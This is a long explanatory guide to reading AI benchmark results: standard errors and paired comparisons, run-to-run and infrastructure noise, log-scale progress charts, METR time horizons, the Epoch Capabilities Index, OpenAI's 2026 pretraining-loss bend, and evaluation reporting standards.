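| 30 (one year's two AIME exams) | 7.9 points | ±15.5 |
| 113 (DeepSWE) | 4.1 points | ±8.0 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 3.1 points | ±6.0 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.9 points | ±3.8 |
| 5,000 (MATH) | 0.6 points | ±1.2 |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Much of the current advice on error bars comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), in which Miller, an Anthropic researcher, applied standard methods from other sciences to AI benchmarks. Miller recommended reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

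The simple formula fails on small tests and at extreme scores. A model that solves 20 out of 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20. For 85 out of 113, the Wilson interval is 67% to 82%, almost the same as the simple interval, so the correction hardly matters for a typical DeepSWE score.

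Related tasks cause a bigger problem. If ten questions are variants of one template, a model that fails the first will probably fail the others, so they provide less information than ten separate questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 maths problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem had its own template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the overlap between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple standard error. DeepSWE should need little correction, because its 113 tasks come from 91 repositories.

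### Why more runs don't remove all the luck

Two kinds of luck affect a score. A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the benchmark may happen to include tasks that suit the model. Repeating the test averages out the first kind but not the second, because every run uses the same tasks.

Miller worked through an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Here is what it implies for a benchmark of 113 tasks.

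| Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points |
| 4 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 2.7 points |

On the real DeepSWE, which uses four runs, the standard error of a 75% score is between 2.0 and 4.1 points. It would be 2.0 if every task had the same 75% chance of success, and 4.1 if the model always solved the same tasks.

Readers therefore need to know which source of noise an error bar covers. Epoch AI describes the interval on the DeepSWE leaderboard as run-to-run, so the interval leaves out noise from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticizes the paper behind Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, for the same omission.

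Whether this is a mistake depends on what you want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Only run-to-run luck affects the first, while luck in which questions were chosen also affects the second. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

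Benchmark accuracy is enough if the particular tasks themselves matter. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are all published and a famous open problem in mathematics. But someone choosing a coding agent doesn't need DeepSWE's 113 tasks done again, so generalized accuracy is the right measure for that choice.

Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields. Such a model can assign each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and calculate the chance of a correct answer from the difference between the two. In a simple version, the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Stanford AIMS Lab fits a model of this kind to the DeepSWE results.

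They tested the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's own summary, *New Report*, it gave scores similar to those from simple averaging but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The method also identifies suspiciously hard questions and shows whether a model's failures come from a few difficult questions or from inconsistent answers. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models.

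The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, which evaluators can partly check against the data. But no statistical model can make the tasks representative. Datacurve did not draw DeepSWE's tasks at random from all programming work, so even a correct interval applies only to tasks like the ones Datacurve wrote.

### Compare the models task by task

The simplest way to test a gap is to combine the two standard errors:

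standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

For two models near 75% on DeepSWE, with one run each, that gives 5.8 points, so the gap would have to exceed 11 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. But this calculation assumes the models attempted different tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, an easy set raises both scores, so much of that luck cancels out of the gap.

A paired comparison uses this by comparing the two models' results on each task. Tasks that both models solve or both fail add nothing to the gap, so the result depends on the tasks that only one model solves. In both invented cases below, model A solves 85 of 113 tasks and model B solves 75, a gap of 8.8 points.

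| | Models often disagree | Models mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve the task | 56 | 71 |
| Only A solves it | 29 | 14 |
| Only B solves it | 19 | 4 |
| Neither solves it | 9 | 24 |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 95% interval for A's lead | −3.1 to +20.8 | +1.7 to +16.0 |

A leads by ten tasks in both cases, so a launch chart would look the same. But only the second case is good evidence that A is better, because its 14–4 split is much less likely to happen by luck than the first case's 29–19 split.

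The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so pairing usually helps. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable when each is run once and the scores are compared without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. After pairing cancels much of the noise from the choice of tasks, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs, which averaging can remove.

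Outsiders can do this only if someone publishes the result for each task. The Stanford AIMS Lab has released these results for 68 systems on DeepSWE, but launch tables give only totals. Miller suggests that developers also report each pairwise difference with its standard error.

Before running a test, it helps to work out how small a gap it could detect. Under one set of plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap. In a second example, with more variation between runs, a 198-question test can detect gaps as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Under the same assumptions as the second example, DeepSWE, with 113 tasks and four runs, would detect gaps as small as about 12 points, which is still much larger than most gaps between leading models.

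### How much scores vary in practice

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models on maths problems 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks more like the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In the paper's later tests with ten seeds, no standard deviation exceeded 9. Even 5 points is a lot on a 30-question test, where each question is worth 3.3 points.

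Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. One group had reported improvements of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning for its Open-RS models. In the new tests, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, and the model it was built on averaged 28.7%. DeepScaleR, which was built on the same model, did show a gain, with 37.0%. It also beat that model by 8 points on AIME 2025, which is better evidence than more runs on the 2024 questions would have been, because the 2025 questions were new. For tests this small, they recommend at least ten seeds.

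An agent's score also varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, testing each of 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Devstral-2's scores ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives twice that, 2.2 points, for a single run at about the same score, because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks.

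Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model's answers repeatable, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs at that setting produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. The calculation accounts only for random variation between runs, so that many runs can show that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not that it is better on other similar tasks.

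A company testing agents on one of its own jobs faces even more variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Identical runs of one pairing typically varied more than the averages of the six pairings did. A comparison based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Three runs were still useful for the job itself, because keeping the best valid result reliably produced a better program.

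### Memory and processor limits

Some differences between testers don't average out, no matter how many times each tester repeats the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the memory and processing power available to the agent.

At the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks at this setting and 0.5% with no limits. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation prevented many of these crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory let agents install large software packages and run heavier tests, and the score rose by almost 4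 points. Overall, the score was 6 points higher with no limits than at the strictest setting.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Limits can also favour one model over another. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard tools and ran out of memory under tight limits, while others wrote the calculation from scratch.

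Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. This is a sensible minimum, but a larger lead can still be noise. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, according to Wang, so if a 75% score from one run is used to estimate accuracy on similar tasks beyond the benchmark, the standard error is more than 4 points. Anthropic's figure of 1 to 2 points for ordinary statistical intervals is too narrow for that estimate.

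### A rule of thumb

When a chart has no error bars, readers can still make a rough check from the number of tasks, n. Wang found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one score. That is at most 50 ÷ √n points, and a convincing gap should be about twice as large. So a reader should doubt any gap smaller than

100 ÷ √n points.

The threshold is 18 points for a benchmark with 30 tasks, 9.4 for 113, 4.5 for 500 and 3.2 for 1,000. GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3 on 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks is above the threshold, but Claude Opus 4.5's 3-point lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same benchmark is below it.

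The rule is too strict when each score is an average of several runs, or when scores are close to 0 or 100%. For a score of 95%, twice the standard error from the formula is less than half the rule's threshold. The rule is too lenient when tasks are closely related, when the testers used different setups, or when a developer picked the best of many variants.

A 95% check applies to one comparison at a time. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, on average one of the gaps will pass the check by chance. But several small leads can add up to good evidence. A model no better than its rival would win at least nine out of ten independent benchmarks only about 1% of the time, provided nobody chose the ten after seeing the results.

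A gap that fails the check may still be real. With 113 tasks, a real 3-point gap will usually fail, so the correct conclusion is that the test was too small to tell whether the models differ.

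## Read a chart of progress over time

A chart of progress puts dates on the horizontal axis and often draws a line through the points. Extending that line into the future is risky because models don't improve just because time passes. Between two dates, developers may have spent more on training, let their models reason for longer or changed the test. When OpenAI published a chart of its training progress in November 2026, Raschka (2026) asked in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* to see the same points plotted against training compute. That version would show how much compute each gain took, which can't be read from dates.

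### One series on two axes

Suppose the best AI agent could do a one-minute job in January 2021, and the length of job it could do quadrupled every year after that. The table shows how high each point would be on a chart 10 centimetres tall.

| January | Length of job | Height, linear axis | Height, log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 minute | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 2022 | 4 minutes | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
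| 2023 | 16 minutes | 0.2 cm | 4 cm |
| 2024 | 64 minutes | 0.6 cm | 6 cm |
| 2025 | 256 minutes | 2.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 2026 | 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The doubling time is

elapsed time × log(2) ÷ log(last value ÷ first value).

The doubling time for this series is 60 months × 0.301 ÷ 3.010 = 6 months. On a log axis, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, and a shorter doubling time gives a steeper one.

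The linear axis hides the early growth. The first three points all lie within two millimetres of the bottom, so progress seems to take off in 2024. A chart drawn in January 2024, with its axis ending at 64 minutes, would have shown the takeoff two years earlier. The growth rate never changed, so the position of the bend depends on where the chart ends.

The log axis flattens recent growth. The step from 1 minute to 4 takes up as much space as the step from 4 hours to 17. It also makes a slowdown easy to miss. If the 2026 agent had managed only 512 minutes, the doubling time for the last year would have been 12 months instead of 6, but the last point would be only one centimetre lower, compared with five on the linear axis.

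The log axis also shrinks error bars. If the true value for 2026 could be anywhere from 400 to 2,600 minutes, that range covers 2.7 centimetres on the log axis but would need more than 21 centimetres on the linear one.

### How the scoring rule bends the curve

A percentage score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. In statistical models that assign each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score as the score approaches 100%.

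| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

A chart of these scores seems to show progress stalling, although ability rose by the same amount each time. The benchmark is nearing saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best systems. Converting each score to its log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), undoes the flattening and turns the scores in the table back into 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The conversion also magnifies noise, so one faulty question can change the result a lot when scores are near 100%.

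Faulty questions can also make benchmark scores level off well below 100%. According to Epoch AI, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's main problem set had errors. If no correct answer to those problems was accepted, a perfect model would have scored 57%, and a model that scored 50% would have solved 88% of the problems without errors.

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy per token rises from 80% to 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and errors are independent, its score goes from 1% to 4%, 12%, 36% and 100%.

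Researchers have disputed how to explain emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. When they graded GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, it improved smoothly with model size.

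Jason Wei, who led the original work on emergence, replied that an exact match is often what matters, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until a certain point in training, then improved, even with a smooth scoring rule. So a sudden jump on a pass/fail chart is weak evidence that ability rose suddenly, though it may mark when a system became useful.

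### METR's time horizon

METR avoided the ceiling of a percentage score by measuring the length of tasks that an agent can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first timed skilled people on software tasks that took from one second to 30 hours. They then ran AI agents about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for each agent:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

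where t is the time the task takes a person and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Here is the curve for an invented agent with h = 1 hour and β = 0.86.

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

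The 80% horizon of this agent is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the real agents Kwa and colleagues studied, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Both kinds of horizon doubled at about the same rate, every 204 and 207 days, so using the 80% horizon lowers the curve but hardly changes its slope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimated that, if the trend continues, agents about 14 months from now will do 80% of the time what today's agents can do half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

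A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and the agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

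METR plots horizons on a log axis because they cover a wide range. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase in 74 months, and the formula gives a doubling time of 6.3 months, or 193 days. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days by fitting a line through all the models, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Using only the two end points gives a shorter time partly because o3 was above the trend.

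The doubling time also depends on the period measured, so it is hard to interpret without its dates. With 2024 models alone, it was 143 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the figure for recent models but much faster than the trend since 2019.

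### How precise the horizons are

The slope of METR's chart is much more certain than the height of any point on it. If the test contains easy tasks, all the models' horizons go up together and the slope stays about the same. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

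The choice of whom to time can matter even more. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. Using the maintainers' times would shorten the measured horizons by a similar factor. If horizons double every 207 days, that would move the whole curve later by roughly 16 to 28 months.

Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a log scale. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes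 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases that cover the same distance on METR's axis.

This weakens the evidence that ability grew steadily as models passed through that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially. Their own estimates, which predicted held-out results better, still rise steeply. They also point out that METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

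### Where the time horizon stands in late 2026

By 2026, the best models had become too capable for the test to measure reliably. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a policy explainer, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours and warned that the figure was noisy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so little data constrains the curve, and solving one or two more of them can change an agent's horizon by hours. METR also listed notable models it had not measured, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so a gap on the chart doesn't mean that progress paused.

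In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. The time horizon therefore mainly describes tasks that a program can check, and a reader shouldn't extend its trend line to all office work.

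### Joining benchmarks into one index

Another way around saturation is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones take over as easier ones fill up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best match all the known scores.

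An invented example shows how this links models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Let a be 1 for both benchmarks. On an easy benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so B is two units more capable than A. On a hard benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, a comparison that is possible only because B was tested on both benchmarks.

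The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the possible table. Epoch AI now uses 59 benchmarks and reports an index value for 264 models. The method depends on several assumptions that a line on a chart doesn't show:

- A single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.
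- The scores are comparable. Epoch AI combines its own tests with public leaderboards and developers' self-reported scores, so differences in harness and settings get into the index.
- The units have no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty fits the data equally well, so it makes no sense to say that a model with an ECI of 165 is 10% better than one with 150.

The index can also make growth look slower than a time horizon does. Ho and colleagues found that record capability rose in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. They then matched capability (C) to METR's time horizons and got horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58). A yearly gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months. The same models would appear to improve steadily on a chart of the index and exponentially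 on a chart of time horizons. Agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is now weaker confirmation than it looks, because the horizons have become one of the ECI's 59 inputs.

### Charts of record-holders

Many progress charts plot only the models that set a new record when they came out, so the line can never go down. Disappointing models are left out, and lucky scores are more likely to be included. Suppose a developer releases eight equally good models in a row, and each score has a chance error with a standard deviation of one point. The record will typically end up 1.4 points above the models' true level, and the chart will show progress even though the models didn't improve.

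Some of the records in Epoch AI's ECI table could be luck of this kind. OpenAI's o3-pro passed o3 by 0.45 points, 147.51 to 147.06, but the interval for o3-pro runs from about 146 to 151. The longer trend is much less likely to be luck. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.55 in March 2026, less than a year after o3, and no plausible error in the scores would erase its 11.5-point gain over o3.

The record can also pass from one company to another, which makes a bend in the line harder to interpret. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the ECI down by developer. The industry's record began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, but this acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company had sped up once, about twofold, but a reader of the combined line might mistake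 the second change for another doubling of the whole industry's pace.

Redrawing a chart can show how much the impression it gives depends on the designer's choices. In November, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic models in *dprkay's Shortform*, first without trend lines, then with only public models, then with only the Opus series. The original chart suggested a smooth acceleration. With the series separated, dprkay thought the points also fitted a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate speed-up. These two readings lead to different forecasts. METR had argued against a jump alone.

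### Points that cost different amounts

A line through record-holders usually connects models that used very different amounts of compute. The ECI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across all effort settings, so a new point may be higher partly because its developer added a higher-effort setting.

A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing the doubling time of the cost with that of the horizon. If both double every six months, an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. If the cost doubles every four months, then in two years the horizon grows 16-fold and the cost 64-fold, so each hour's worth becomes four times as expensive.

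When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers had also increased inference compute and reinforcement learning in the same few months, so Epoch AI couldn't tell from the timing which change caused the acceleration. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not focused on such conditions, which would mean that the acceleration was real but narrower than the other measures implied.

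### Testing a bend in OpenAI's loss curve

The most striking bend of 2026 appeared in log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on inference compute. It measures how well a model has learned to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record of its models' log-perplexity and proposed the measure as a shared standard for AI developers.

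To calculate a model's loss, a tester shows the model a text and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gave one correct token a 50% chance and another a 25% chance, its loss over the two is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability the models gave the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

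A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, so a better fit alone doesn't prove that anything changed. The bend may come from a fault in the measurement. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Ord suspected such a fault, and that OpenAI acknowledged the sample of code was small.

Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old system and a model's average loss per token is 1.0. If the new system splits the file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.11, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. That would cancel five years of improvement at the old rate. Without a correction, such a change could make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall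 in 2026.

Another possibility is that the training data changed. The sample is all code, so a developer could lower this loss by training on more code, without improving the model's predictions of other text as much.

The bend may also be real but temporary. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slope should become less steep when the backlog runs out. If AI systems are speeding up research, the slope should stay steep or get steeper. The existing data points can't distinguish these explanations, but the next few models should help.

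The figure of seven is fragile because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If the old rate had been 0.039 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be four. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, states that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports a smaller change. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

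Techkoll also reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching bend in early 2026. METR researchers suggested an explanation in a December 5 note: scores on these indexes depend on the quality of the pretrained model and on how well it uses extra output tokens, and OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

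The 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss is therefore probably real, since it is large and Anthropic's curve moved the same way. But it measures how fast pretraining is improving, mostly at one company, so it doesn't show that AI progress as a whole sped up sevenfold.

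## Report a result so that others can check it

Most of these checks depend on details that only the tester can supply. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to choose between two published SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. The testers had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime. Both testers had worked reasonably, but neither had published enough for a reader to judge whether the scores were comparable.

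Since 2025, several groups have tried to standardize what testers publish.

### Who wrote the standards, and for whom

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft called AI 800-2. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains, its practices are voluntary and cover benchmarks that a program can run and score, for both language models and agents. The main audience is technical staff at companies that build, buy or test AI. Comments closed on March 31, but NIST had listed no final version among its announcements by late November. By then it had moved on to another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI stands for super intelligence, and uplift usually means how much access to AI improves what people can do.)

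In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the EU published their own advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It builds on the NIST draft and advises outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or evaluate agents, although many of its practices apply to agents too.

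The most detailed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It is a voluntary standard for the reports that developers publish alongside new models. So far it covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that someone could misuse, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

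Two proposals have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a preliminary one-page format for summarizing a model's evaluations. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, is a working system that collects published results and marks what is missing from them. It takes details of each test run from Every Eval Ever, a shared data format and public collection of results. Its 28 fields are all optional.

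The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a legal requirement. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. According to the Network, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the score holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same score). Reproducing a score takes the task list, the settings and the number of attempts, so this requirement implies a good deal of disclosure. But it applies to safety tests of the most capable models, not to the coding scores in a launch chart.

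### Cost and attempts

The standards are weakest on cost. The Network lists cost control as a principle of test design, but by this it means that evaluators should choose a number of questions and repetitions they can afford. STREAM's checklist has no item for cost, and the sample cards by Dhar and colleagues have no column for it. For agents, Reuel and colleagues do include the limits placed on a run, but a limit shows only the most a system could have spent, which may be far more than it did.

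Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for much more. They designed a manifest, a small data file that a harness can write automatically at the end of a run. It records input and output tokens, tool calls, elapsed time, and the cost in dollars with the source of the prices. Readers could have used those figures to work out the cost of every dot on OpenAI's unnumbered o1 chart. However, their scoring rules give a paper full marks for reporting any one of tokens, dollars or time. Elapsed time alone is a poor measure of cost, because it would be the same for one agent working for an hour as for 50 agents working in parallel for an hour.

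Guidance on reporting attempts is better. The Network tells evaluators to report the effort setting next to the result and to state how they combined several attempts into one score. xAI labelled Grok 3's consensus score but gave no consensus score for o3-mini-high. A rule about attempts therefore helps only if it applies to every bar in a chart.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the NIST draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers had found that agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn in the final version that a single run can't establish that a model is reliable.

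### Tasks, baselines and uncertainty

Under STREAM's checklist, a report should state how many items a test contained. OpenAI would then have had to state that GPT-5's SWE-bench Verified score came from 477 tasks, but readers who didn't know that the benchmark has 500 wouldn't have realized that some were missing. The manifest prevents this by recording the benchmark's version, the subset and the number of tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give only partial credit for a phrase like "we evaluate on the test set".

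Reuel and colleagues attach every score to a path from a family of benchmarks down to a single measurement. Their example is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The path shows that the number comes from Artificial Analysis and describes accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller set of questions than MATH.

Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting prompts until the model does well on the same questions they report. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score. But scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a quarter of them is about 50, and for a model that scores 75%, the standard error rises from 3.1 to 6.1 points. On a small benchmark, it makes more sense to adjust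 the prompts on similar questions from another source.

The Network's advice on detecting faulty setups is more doubtful. It tells testers to compare early results with the developer's published score and investigate any large discrepancy. This catches real faults, but testers who look for mistakes only when their score differs from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. The comparison is also meant to use a practice set of perhaps two to five questions, which is too few. If a fault cut a model's accuracy from 75% to 40%, the model would still get at least three out of five questions right 32% of the time.

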